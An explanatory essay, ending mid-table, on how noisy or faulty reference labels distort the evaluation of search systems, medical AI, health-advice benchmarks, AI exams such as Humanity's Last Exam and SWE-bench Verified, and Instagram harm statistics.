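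In a large collection with the same proportions, measuring precision to within ten points takes about 90 labels. Measuring recall that well takes about 2,400 labels from the passed items alone, because only about one in 240 of those items is a miss. If responsive documents were ten times rarer and the rater's precision and recall stayed the same, measuring recall would take roughly 24,000 of these labels.

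More labels do not help if the checker makes mistakes. Suppose the checker wrongly calls 0.5% of irrelevant items relevant. Among the 9,702 irrelevant items that the rater did not flag, this would add about 49 false misses to the 40 real ones, and estimated recall would fall from 80% to 64%. The same error rate would hardly affect estimated precision, because only 98 of the flagged items are irrelevant. At the 4% rate implied for TREC's assessors on prepay transactions, estimated recall would fall below 30%. This helps explain why, as Grossman and Cormack report, TREC's preliminary scores differed dramatically from the scores after appeals.

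In a small sample, a single label can change the estimate substantially. If one of the two apparent misses was the checker's mistake, the estimate rises from 77% to 87%. If the checker overlooked a third miss, it falls to 69%. An organisation should therefore send every apparent miss, here only two documents, to its most senior expert. To find misses that the checker overlooked, the expert would also have to read the other 398.

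### Gold, silver and bronze judges

Search companies face the same choice between a few expensive labels and many cheap ones. Bailey and colleagues (2008) studied three kinds of judge in a TREC task that involved finding key documents on a subject. Gold judges were experts in the field who had written the search topics. Silver judges were experts who had not written the topics, and bronze judges were not experts and had not written the topics. The three groups often disagreed, which caused small but consistent changes in the scores and rankings of search systems.

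Ranking search systems is easier than measuring how good each one is. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025), two new people labelled results for every topic in a 2019 search test. They often disagreed with the original labels, but the ranking of the systems stayed stable. When the researchers scored the human judges as if they were search systems, the test could no longer meaningfully distinguish the best systems from people. Once a system matches the reference labels as well as another person does, a higher score may only mean that it has learned one judge's preferences.

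*Further Insights on Drawing Sound Conclusions from Noisy Judgments* (Goldberg, Trotman and colleagues, 2018) shows how to use a few gold labels to correct scores based on many bronze ones. The gold judge re-rates a sample to estimate the bronze judges' error rates, which are then used to correct the scores by the same method that recovers true prevalence from a rater's confusion matrix. The margin of error also includes the uncertainty in those error rates, since they are estimated from a limited number of gold labels.

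When Goldberg and colleagues applied the method to data from Bailey's study, it gave an impossible result. For the highest-scoring system, the bronze judges had recognised only 17 of the 38 results that the gold judges considered relevant, and the corrected share of relevant results would be about 130%. They concluded that the data were not good enough to compare the top two systems.

They also tested the method at the online marketplace eBay, where several of them worked. As in the Legal Track, somebody first had to decide what was relevant. Under eBay's guidelines, for instance, basketball shoes are not relevant to the search "basketball", because shoppers who want shoes can easily add the word. Bronze judges rated the top three results for thousands of searches in January and February 2015. The share of results they judged relevant rose from 62.6% to 63.9%, and a standard significance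 test gave a p-value of 0.011, which suggests the change was real.

An in-house expert then re-rated 143 results. The bronze judges had recognised 43 of the 59 relevant ones and correctly rejected 67 of the 84 irrelevant ones. After correction, the scores were 80.5% and 82.8%, each with a standard error of about nine percentage points. The p-value was now 0.841, and Goldberg and colleagues concluded that the improvement was illusory.

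That conclusion goes too far because eBay measured the judges' error rates once and used them for both months, while the calculation treats them as two separate measurements. If the judges were equally accurate in both months, their errors would make a real difference look smaller but could not create one, and the original test would be valid.

The judges' accuracy may have changed, especially since eBay's contractor might have used different judges in February. If the judges had become just 1.6 percentage points better at recognising relevant results, that would explain the entire increase. The expert's sample could measure that rate only to within about 11 points. A large enough set of gold labels from each month could have settled the question, but rating thousands more searches would not have.

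## Medical images and health advice: when specialists disagree

In the TREC test, one senior lawyer settled every appeal. Medicine often has no such authority, because well-qualified specialists can read the same image differently. Developers of medical AI therefore build reference labels from several specialists' opinions, and the way they combine them affects how good a model appears.

Google has tried two ways of combining specialists' judgements in its work on diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause vision loss. Graders assign a photograph of the retina one of five grades: none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. The signs can be tiny. A microaneurysm, a small bulge in a blood vessel, may be the only sign of mild disease, but a small haemorrhage in the same place would make the grade moderate.

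### From voting to discussion

For the model that Google published in 2016, ophthalmologists graded the images independently and the majority grade became the reference label. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning*, compared voting with discussion on 1,813 photographs. Three retina specialists first graded every image alone. They then discussed each disputed image until they reached a consensus. Three ophthalmologists from outside the panel graded the same images.

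The table compares everyone's independent grades with the panel's final grades. Recall and the false positive rate are calculated for moderate or worse disease. Weighted kappa covers all five grades, with larger penalties for larger errors.

| | Recall | False positive rate | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina specialist A | 74.6% | 0.9% | 0.82 |
| Retina specialist B | 74.4% | 0.7% | 0.80 |
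| Retina specialist C | 82.1% | 0.7% | 0.91 |
| Majority of the specialists | 88.1% | 0.6% | 0.91 |
| Ophthalmologist A | 75.2% | 0.9% | 0.84 |
| Ophthalmologist B | 74.9% | 2.1% | 0.80 |
| Ophthalmologist C | 76.4% | 2.5% | 0.82 |
| Majority of the ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 1.9% | 0.87 |

Most individuals missed about a quarter of the 210 cases that the panel finally graded as moderate or worse. Voting helped, but the specialists' own majority vote still missed 25 of them. It missed a much larger share of the mild cases, grading 58 of 125 as healthy. Weighted kappa is still high because it penalises one-grade errors only lightly. Discussion changed 113 of the majority's grades, 97 of them to a more severe grade.

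### Why discussion finds what voting misses

A retina specialist reviewed the 193 images on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the panel and gave a likely reason for each. Missed microaneurysms accounted for 36%, and confusion between microaneurysms and haemorrhages for 16%. Another 20% involved artefacts, such as dust on the lens that looks like a lesion, and the ophthalmologists had usually graded these images too severely.

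If only one of three graders notices a microaneurysm, the other two outvote that grader, but in a discussion the grader can point to the spot and the others can look again. The panel discussed only images on which its members had disagreed, so in all 25 cases that the majority missed, at least one specialist had dissented from the start.

Because the check covered only disagreements, an image that all three specialists had wrongly labelled healthy kept that label. If a model correctly detects the disease in such an image, its answer is counted as a false positive.

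Discussion also revealed that some of the specialists had misunderstood the protocol for grading macular oedema, a related condition. They had counted fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre of the retina, while the protocol said one. A vote would have adopted whichever interpretation was more common on the panel.

The specialists also agreed on sharper boundaries between grades, because the standard definitions were ambiguous in places. The ophthalmologists never heard about these refinements, so some of their apparent errors may only be differences in convention. All three specialists said they had graded more precisely than in everyday practice.

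### The risk of a persuasive colleague

The main objection to open discussion is that a confident or senior member may sway the others. The consensus is then closer to one opinion than three, as with the FBI's fingerprint examiners.

Krause and colleagues' results do not show whether this happened. Specialist C's first grades were the closest to the consensus, which could mean C was the best grader or the most persuasive. But C had initially missed about 38 of the 210 cases, so C must have changed their mind fairly often.

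The study compared one panel before and after discussion, and Krause and colleagues suggest comparing different panels next. The meme-labelling project provides some indirect evidence for discussion, since annotators' joint answers matched an expert's better than their individual answers did. However, the expert had also been coaching them.

An organisation could test for undue influence by hiding who gave which initial grade, asking for written reasons, and collecting a private grade from each member after the discussion. If the private grades often differed from the announced consensus, some members had agreed without being convinced.

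### What the new labels did to the model

Krause and colleagues scored models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. For moderate or worse disease, the choice of reference label changed the results as follows:

| Reference label | 2016 model | 2016 model, higher resolution | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists' majority | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
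| Specialists' consensus | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

Judged by the consensus, the old model was slightly worse than it had seemed and the total improvement was larger.

The difference mattered more for mild disease. The 2016 model used images 299 pixels wide, in which a microaneurysm may fill one pixel or less. At 779 pixels, it fills about seven. Raising the resolution increased the AUC for mild or worse disease from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus labels, but by only about 0.01 against the majority labels. This is probably because the majority had labelled nearly half of the mild cases healthy, so detecting more microaneurysms did little to improve the model's measured performance. A team with only the majority labels might have decided that higher resolution was not worthwhile.

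Google also had specialists adjudicate 3,737 images for development, equal to 0.22% of the training set. It used these images to choose settings such as the resolution and the network design, not to train the model. Krause and colleagues credit this small set with substantial improvements. That is plausible, but the new model also had more training data, and the study did not compare it with a version tuned on majority labels.

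The finished model found 204 of the 210 moderate or worse cases and wrongly flagged 123 other images. The ophthalmologists' majority decision found 176 and wrongly flagged 31. Google had set the model to favour recall, which is sensible for screening.

### How medical-imaging teams check their experts

Adjudicating every image would cost too much, so teams try to prevent disagreements before large-scale labelling begins. *Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling* (Freeman, Hammel and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 12 people at one organisation who worked on AI for eye, skin, radiology and pathology images. One manager described a project in which half the raters had understood a question one way and half another, which made at least half the data useless.

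Teams learned to test their instructions first. A few raters label a small batch, and the team calculates Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how much the raters agree. If it is too low, the team asks the raters how they understood the cases with the most disagreement, rewrites the guidelines and tries again. Some guidelines ran to 87 pages. A clear but medically wrong rule could also produce high enough agreement, but clinicians helped write the guidelines, which should reduce that risk.

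Expertise can make someone a worse rater. One glaucoma team's best rater was an optometrist, not a glaucoma specialist. A clinician on the team explained, "When you are the expert, you rely on your gut". Many of the specialists' habits make sense in a clinic, where a doctor who sees a serious problem and a minor one may reasonably concentrate on the serious one. But if the doctor labels images the same way, a model trained on those labels may become worse at detecting the minor problem. Doctors who treat advanced disease tend to avoid false alarms, while those who screen patients tend to avoid missing cases.

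To make raters more consistent, the glaucoma team asked them about 11 features of the optic nerve before asking for an overall risk rating. All the teams tested new raters on cases with known answers and showed them explanations of their mistakes. Some teams had raters retake the test until they scored 100%. This is useful training, but a perfect final score is poor evidence of how accurate a rater will be on new images.

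"Best" here means closest to the team's answer key. A specialist who intuitively recognises a real sign of disease that the guidelines leave out will lose marks for a correct judgement. Following patients to see who develops glaucoma might reveal this, but collecting more labels under the same guidelines would not.

Only one of the four teams slipped seeded items into normal work. That team caught a rater who worked unusually fast and marked almost every image as healthy. The rater's recall was close to zero, but because disease was rare in the set, their accuracy was not dramatically lower than their colleagues'. The other teams said that suitable test cases were too difficult or expensive to obtain, so they could have had similar raters without knowing.

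### Keeping the disagreement

Discussion works best when the image contains the evidence and a panel member has overlooked it. A photograph of a skin condition may not contain enough information for a diagnosis, no matter how long the panel discusses it. A dermatologist seeing the patient in person could ask questions or order a test.

Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, studied a Google dataset in which dermatologists chose from 419 skin conditions. Each dermatologist could list several diagnoses in order of likelihood. The usual method gives a condition one point for each first place, half a point for each second and a third of a point for each third place. The condition with the most points becomes the reference label.

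For one image, six dermatologists were split mainly between haemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. If tied conditions get full points, haemangioma scores 3.5 and melanoma 3.3. The reference label is then haemangioma, with no record that melanoma scored almost as high.

Stutz and colleagues keep it by using a probability distribution over the possible conditions:

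1. A statistical model uses the dermatologists' rankings to generate many plausible distributions. How much these vary depends on a setting for how far to trust the dermatologists.
2. Each distribution has a most likely condition. For this image it is sometimes haemangioma and sometimes melanoma.
3. The AI model's score for the image is the share of distributions whose most likely condition is among the model's top three answers.
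4. The average over all images is the uncertainty-adjusted accuracy.

One AI model listed haemangioma but not melanoma among its top three answers, and another listed both. Both models are correct against the single label. The new method gives the first 0.70 and the second 1.00, which seems fairer when one of the possibilities is cancer.

For at least a quarter of the images, the most likely condition was significantly uncertain. The researchers' choice among plausible labels could change a classifier's overall accuracy by up to four percentage points, so a lead of one or two points over a rival could depend on how the developers had combined the dermatologists' opinions. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) reports that a classifier for the same task had a top-three accuracy of 72.6% against the single label.

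The adjusted score, too, is only an estimate of accuracy. It falls when the dermatologists are trusted less, and Stutz and colleagues found no obviously correct level of trust, so they report a range. The score also depends on the statistical model, and an alternative version gave the AI model that omitted melanoma 0.52 instead of 0.70. Both versions assume that the dermatologists err independently, and neither can reliably distinguish an ambiguous photograph from careless labelling.

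Developers can get some of the benefit more simply by reporting scores separately for clear and disputed cases. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, 2024) reports that a Google model's top-three accuracy was 82% when three dermatologists agreed and 63% when all three differed. Dermatologists' accuracy fell further, from 92% to 62%. The disputed cases may be harder, but their reference labels are also less reliable. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that when the correct answer is uncertain enough, an expert may score no better than someone labelling at random.

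### HealthBench: physicians grade health advice

Advice from a chatbot is harder to grade than an image, because many different answers can be good. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, therefore breaks each judgement into smaller ones. For 5,000 health conversations, physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, such as whether the answer refers an emergency to urgent care. An answer gains or loses up to ten points for each criterion it meets, and HealthBench uses the language model GPT-4.1 to check which ones it meets.

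Most criteria apply to a single conversation. Another 34, the "consensus" criteria, apply across many conversations, and OpenAI says at least two physicians validated this part of the benchmark. To test the automated grader, OpenAI had physicians apply the consensus criteria to chatbots' answers.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 HealthBench judgements by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged the same answer on the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, this gives a kappa of a little under 0.4.

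GPT-4.1's macro-F1 against the physicians was 0.709. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" and one for "not met". A grader that always answered "met" would match 77% of the physicians' judgements but have a macro-F1 of about 0.44. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. When *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test on a sample of 3,000 answers, the macro-F1 was 0.707.

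Agreeing with physicians as often as they agree with each other is a lower standard than it sounds. Suppose every criterion has a right answer and physicians err independently at the same rate. If two physicians disagree 22.5% of the time, each is right about 87% of the time. A perfect grader would then agree with each physician about 87% of the time, while a grader that agreed with them only 77.5% of the time would make as many mistakes as a physician. If physicians instead disagree because they have different but reasonable standards, the grader's disagreements with them may not be mistakes.

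The test also covers only the consensus criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* used HealthBench to grade Google's AI-generated search summaries, and 85% of the criteria were each specific to one conversation. GPT-4.1 could be better or worse at applying those than at applying the consensus criteria.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that some of the disagreement may be avoidable. Physicians disagreed in 28% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, and in 13% when it had neither problem. Real medical uncertainty made no difference, perhaps because physicians can agree on how an answer should handle it. Adding the missing details to the conversations might therefore help, though these problems explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data cannot separate momentary slips from lasting differences of opinion.

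### How newer benchmarks changed the review

OpenAI involved more physicians in checking the criteria for HealthBench Professional, released in April 2026. *HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) describes criteria that three or more physicians wrote and repeatedly adjudicated over three phases. The benchmark has 525 tasks that clinicians might bring to a chatbot, and OpenAI deliberately included more of those that were difficult for its models.

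OpenAI also had specialists answer the tasks themselves, with unlimited time and web access. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, the physicians scored 43.7 and OpenAI's best system scored 59.0 on the benchmark, which OpenAI had built itself.

The physicians' low score also raises the question of what the criteria measure. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark, had a similar result. Physicians wrote 30 criteria for each of 2,500 cases. Other physicians then answered 285 of the cases, and their answers met only about 10 of the 30 criteria on average. Inexperience could explain this, since many of the physicians involved were still in training. The more likely explanation is that the criteria list everything a thorough answer could include, while doctors write down what they consider important.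 A model can therefore outscore doctors by being more complete, without necessarily giving better advice.

Asking physicians to compare whole answers avoids this problem. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a separate panel of physicians rated answers from the newer GPT-5.5 Instant above those written by physicians. OpenAI doesn't say whether the panel knew which answers came from a model. It also uses physicians' feedback to improve ChatGPT and to write the criteria for evaluating it, so the model may have learned the preferences of the people who set the test.

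For ClinConsensus, a second physician reviewed every case, and senior clinicians then checked a random sample of about 20% of the remaining cases and corrected or removed the faulty ones. This improves the cases they checked, but if they found faults in 5% of the sample, about 5% of the unchecked cases would probably still have faults. Zheng and colleagues could also have used the audit to estimate the fault rate in the unchecked cases.

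For *MedRealMM* (2026), another Chinese benchmark, a language model drafts the criteria and physicians send back corrections until they have none left. This saves physicians time, but reviewers may find it easier to correct errors in a draft than to notice omissions. The developers could check this by having other physicians write criteria for some of the same cases without seeing the draft, then counting the important points that appear only in those physicians' criteria.

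## Exams for AI models: experts re-check the answer key

HealthBench grades each answer against many criteria, but most exams for AI models have only one accepted answer per question. An expert usually writes both the question and the answer, which becomes the reference label. If the expert's answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly gets no credit.

### What a faulty answer key does to scores

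If an exam has 1,000 questions and its answer key is wrong on 100 of them, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90%. A model that scores 93% must have matched at least 30 of the wrong answers. It may have seen the key in training, made the same mistakes as the experts who wrote it, or guessed what they had in mind.

More generally:

score = (1 − e) × a + e × m

Here e is the share of wrong answers in the key, a is the model's accuracy on the other questions, and m is the share of the wrong answers that the model reproduces. If 10% of the key is wrong, a model that gets 95% of the questions with correct keys right and reproduces none of the wrong answers scores 85.5%. A model that gets 90% of the questions with correct keys right but has memorised half of the wrong answers scores 86%, so the weaker model ranks higher.

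A faulty key also makes models look overconfident. If a model answers every question correctly with 99% confidence, it will score only 90% against a key that is wrong on 10% of the questions.

### How experts wrote Humanity's Last Exam

By 2025 leading models scored above 90% on popular exams, which left little room to measure further progress, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data-labelling company Scale AI therefore built Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions in mathematics, the sciences and other academic subjects. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, describe how they collected the questions:

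1. A specialist submits a question, a short or multiple-choice answer, and an explanation of the answer.
2. Several leading models try the question. If they get it right, the organisers reject it.
3. Reviewers with graduate degrees comment on the surviving questions, and the specialists revise them.
4. In a second round, organisers and reviewers choose which questions to accept.

The reviewers checked whether each question followed the guidelines, but they did not have to verify the full explanation of the answer if that would take more than five minutes. For a question that takes a specialist hours, the reference label therefore depended largely on the person who wrote it.

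The second step also concentrated errors in the exam. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions and 50 of the answers are wrong. If the models answer 70% of the other 950 correctly, removing those leaves 285 sound questions. Almost all of the 50 faulty ones remain too, because models are unlikely to give the same wrong answer. The filtering alone raises the share of wrong answers from 5% to about 15%.

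These errors mattered little in early 2025, when the best model scored only 8%, but they matter much more now that scores are higher. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. If 15% of the answer key were wrong and the model gave none of those wrong answers, it would have answered about 87% of the other questions correctly.

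### Two audits, two error rates

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that the audit covered 321 text-only questions. Using an AI agent that searches scientific papers, along with independent experts, FutureHouse found that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on how one interpreted the question or the evidence. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives a more precise figure for the contradicted answers.

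If the 321 questions were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 24% to 34%. That interval doesn't account for mistakes by the agent or the experts, and it depends on counting the 20% of answers that were unclear as acceptable. If the unclear answers were counted as doubtful instead, about half of all the answers would be in doubt.

The organisers' own audits produced lower figures. They recruited university students to solve 200 of the exam's questions in full. Students who disagreed with the key discussed the question with its author and the organisers until they all agreed. The organisers used the results to find common faults, such as answers that depended on rounding, and removed or revised similar questions. A second audit of 200 different questions gave an estimated disagreement rate of 15.4%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points.

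That figure covers all subjects. After FutureHouse's audit, the organisers had several experts review questions in biology, chemistry and health, and estimated a disagreement rate of about 18%.

### Why the rates differ

Most of the gap between 18% and 29% could come from how the organisers counted disagreements. Phan and colleagues report that their rate would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question.

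A calculation shows how much this rule can matter. Suppose 15% of the answers in a key are wrong, and three reviewers, working independently, each reject 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. About 14% of all the answers will be rejected by a majority of the reviewers, and about 27% will be rejected by at least one.

The organisers prefer several reviewers because one sometimes knew a crucial fact, such as the contents of a decades-old paper, that confirmed an answer the others doubted. This is a good reason not to trust a lone dissenter automatically, but the dissenter could also be the only reviewer who knows the paper that refutes an answer. As with Google's eye photographs, discussing the dissenter's evidence settles these questions better than counting votes under either rule.

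The two audits also used different standards. FutureHouse compared answers with published research, while the organisers had deliberately included questions based on specialists' unpublished laboratory experience. An answer based on such experience could conflict with the literature and still be right, although others would find it very hard to check. Some multiple-choice questions asked only for the most plausible of the listed options, but the organisers say some outside reviewers looked for support for the answer as a general claim, which is a harder test.

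The organisers had an interest in a low error rate, and FutureHouse was promoting AI tools for checking scientific claims, so neither was impartial. A better test would be to give several specialists the questions without the official answers and investigate every case where their answers differed from the key. For now, the two error rates imply that a model that answered every question correctly would score between about 71% and 82% on these subjects.

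### Corrected versions of the exam

The organisers ran a bug bounty, which rewarded people for reporting faulty questions, and planned a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling. FutureHouse released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that it had vetted. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked the exam's questions and answers, revised faulty ones and kept those it could not resolve visible in a separate disputed set, where other specialists can work on them.

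In 2026 the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* divides it into 500 questions that test reasoning and 500 that test knowledge. A language model marks the exam by deciding whether each answer is equivalent to the reference answer. This allows for differences in wording or notation, but the model marks against the key and cannot correct it.

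*Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond, which means it missed about 320 questions. If 5% of the answers in the key were still wrong, up to 50 of those misses, or about one in six, could be due to errors in the key.

How the makers of a smaller exam choose its questions also affects what the scores mean. If they keep only questions whose answers independent specialists can confirm, they remove many errors, but also some sound questions that very few people can answer. Dropping questions on which strong models disagree with the key also removes many errors, but it makes the exam easier for those models. A higher score on a corrected exam may therefore come partly from the choice of questions. Comparing old and new scores on only the questions left unchanged would separate this effect from other causes.

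### SWE-bench Verified: when tests reject working code

In programming exams, the answer key is usually a set of automated tests. SWE-bench takes its tasks from real bugs that developers fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the bug and the unfixed code, and must write its own fix. It succeeds if its code passes the tests that came with the original developer's fix, which are hidden from the model.

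The tests in SWE-bench are written by people to define what a correct fix should do, and they can reject fixes that work. In 2024 OpenAI had experienced software engineers screen 1,699 tasks for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. Three engineers independently reviewed each task, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

By early 2026 the best score had reached 80.9% and was rising slowly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a further team checked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

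| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features the description does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| No serious fault found | 40.6% | 56 |

One task was to make a program read Python's type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description, so a working fix that used another name failed. In another task, the tests covered three bugs that the original developer had fixed at once, but the description covered only one of them.

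All 82 faulty tasks had passed the 2024 screening. An engineer who reads the tests alongside the original fix may not notice that the tests depend on an arbitrary name, because the fix uses the same name. The fault becomes obvious when somebody solves the problem in a different way, as models had done thousands of times by the time of the re-check.

### Why failed tasks are a biased sample

The figure of 59.4% applies to tasks that o3 struggled with, and is much too high for the whole set. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, 82 of the 500, or 16.4%, would be faulty. The true share could be higher, since nobody audited the other tasks.

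A model will usually fail a task when the tests reject correct solutions, so faulty tasks pile up among its failures. The better the model, the stronger this effect becomes. In the following example, an exam has 1,000 tasks, and 50 are so faulty that no model can pass them:

| Model's success rate on the 950 sound tasks | Sound tasks failed | Faulty tasks failed | Faulty share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
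| 60% | 380 | 50 | 12% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 95% | about 48 | 50 | 51% |

The exam is equally faulty in all three rows. To repair an exam, an organisation should therefore start with the tasks that its best model fails, because experts will find more faults per hour there. It also needs to check a random sample of the tasks the model passes if it wants to know how faulty the exam is. If engineers had checked 100 randomly chosen tasks from the 362 unaudited ones and found no faults, OpenAI could have concluded with 95% confidence that at most about 3% of the 362, or 11 tasks, were faulty.

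Auditors who review only the tasks that models fail also miss tests that are too lenient. If a task's tests accept broken code, models can pass the task and auditors never review it. The appeals process in the TREC legal test had the same limitation.

### Passing a test that should be impossible

With 82 faulty tasks, a model that passed every sound task and no others would score 83.6%. The best score was 80.9%, but models may have had considerably more room to improve than that gap suggests, because they had also passed some of the faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If those 31 were among the 82, a model that solved 400 tasks in total, including those 31, would have solved only 369 of the 418 sound tasks, or 88%.

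Some of these passes probably came from exposure to the original fixes, which are public. One task in the web framework Django required a parameter, "edit_only", that the description did not specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that a later version of Django had introduced a parameter with that name. OpenAI then used another model to generate questions about the tasks for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and found that each could reproduce details of some original fixes or descriptions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

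OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of all tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the recommended replacement for SWE-bench Verified, were broken. That may be a larger share than in SWE-bench Verified, where at least 16.4% of all tasks were broken. The 59.4% figure for SWE-bench Verified is not comparable because it covers only part of the benchmark.

### Using models to search for errors

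Researchers were using models to find faulty labels well before these exams existed. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt and colleagues (2021) examined ten widely used test sets using confident learning, a method that flags an item when a model gives a different label from the official one with high confidence. The confidence threshold for each label depends on how sure the model typically is about that label, so the method allows for labels that are harder to recognise. People then re-rated the flagged items, and the researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. The true figure could be higher because the estimate excludes errors the model didn't flag. Correcting or removing the errors did not change the ranking of models on the benchmarks.

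Few people can check a research-level mathematics problem. For FrontierMath, a benchmark of such problems run by the research group Epoch AI, a second mathematician reviewed each problem without knowing who had written it. The wiki systems-analysis.ru reports that a further review of 35 problems found two with wrong answers, six with missing assumptions and two that were too easy to guess.

AI models later helped find many more errors. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of these errors were real. A human review followed. The version released in June addressed errors in 42% of problems and left 338 problems in the full set, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

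The earlier review may have found faults at a similar rate. Only two of its 35 problems (6%) had wrong answers, but if the ten faults were all in different problems, 29% of the sample was faulty. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 16% to 45%, which includes the later figure. Reviewing a few hundred problems would have narrowed the interval to about ten percentage points, but models could not yet do much of the work, so it would have taken a great deal of mathematicians' time.

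## Instagram: what the rules count and what users report

A teenager may say that a comment was bullying when a trained reviewer finds that it breaks no rule. Neither can prove the other wrong, as a mathematician could with an answer in FrontierMath's key, because they are answering different questions. Meta has measured harm on Instagram using both reviewers' labels and users' reports. In 2021 it estimated from the labels that hate speech made up 0.02% of views, while a quarter of users said they had seen discrimination on Instagram in the past week.

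The second kind of figure became public largely through Arturo Béjar, who led Facebook's work on user safety from 2009 to 2015 and consulted for Instagram from 2019 to 2021. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), he told a US Senate subcommittee that Meta's published figures grossly understated how often users were harmed.

### A share of views

Facebook labels a sample of views to estimate prevalence, the percentage of views that go to content that breaks the rules. YouTube estimates its violative view rate this way too. Facebook compares the method to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. Prevalence includes views of violations that Facebook removed late, wrongly left up or never noticed, which a count of removed posts would miss.

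In 2021 a senior executive put hate speech at 0.05% of views on Facebook, according to CCDH's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, a report by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate. Meta's enforcement report for the third quarter of that year gave these figures:

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| Bullying and harassment | 0.14–0.15% | 0.05–0.06% |

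By early 2025 the figure for bullying on Facebook was 0.07–0.08%.

Counting views makes sense for content that harms whoever sees it, such as graphic violence. It works less well for bullying, where most of the harm falls on one person. If a girl and 30 classmates see a post that humiliates her, that counts as 31 violating views, the same as when 31 strangers scroll past a crude insult to a celebrity.

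### A survey of bad experiences

Instagram (2024) describes its own survey, the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, in slides that became an exhibit in a New Mexico court case. Between 27 June and 8 July 2021, researchers surveyed a random sample of users (almost 240,000, according to CCDH). Each person answered five questions chosen at random from 22.

One question was "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" For bullying, users were asked whether anyone had insulted, threatened or excluded them, damaged their reputation or contacted them inappropriately. They could answer that this had happened in the last seven days, longer ago, or never. Including an option for older experiences discourages people from reporting them as recent.

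CCDH gives these results for users of all ages in the past week:

| Experience | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Saw false or misleading content | 30.3% |
| Saw discrimination | 25.3% |
| Felt worse about themselves because of others' posts | 19.2% |
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 11.9% |
| Saw someone harm themselves or threaten to | 6.7% |

Overall, 51.6% of respondents had experienced at least one of the five problems they were asked about. The share was 54.1% at ages 13 to 15, 57.3% at 16 and 17, and 31.2% at 45 and over.

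In October 2021 Béjar emailed Mark Zuckerberg that 51% of Instagram users had had "a bad or harmful experience" in the past week. The figure is a poor estimate of how many people were harmed. The survey's 22 questions also covered seeing too many ads, the app crashing and too few people seeing one's posts, so a user who complained only about ads counted towards the 51%. A user who had been bullied might not have been counted, because most respondents never got the question about bullying.

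The email also contained three figures for 13- to 15-year-olds that were too high. In *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, a collection published by the Senate, Béjar's notes explain that these were percentages of the teenagers who had reported at least one problem, not of all teenagers. Multiplying by 54.1% approximately corrects them:

| Ages 13 to 15, past week | Figure in the email | Share of all users that age |
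|---|---|---|
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 24.4% | about 13% |
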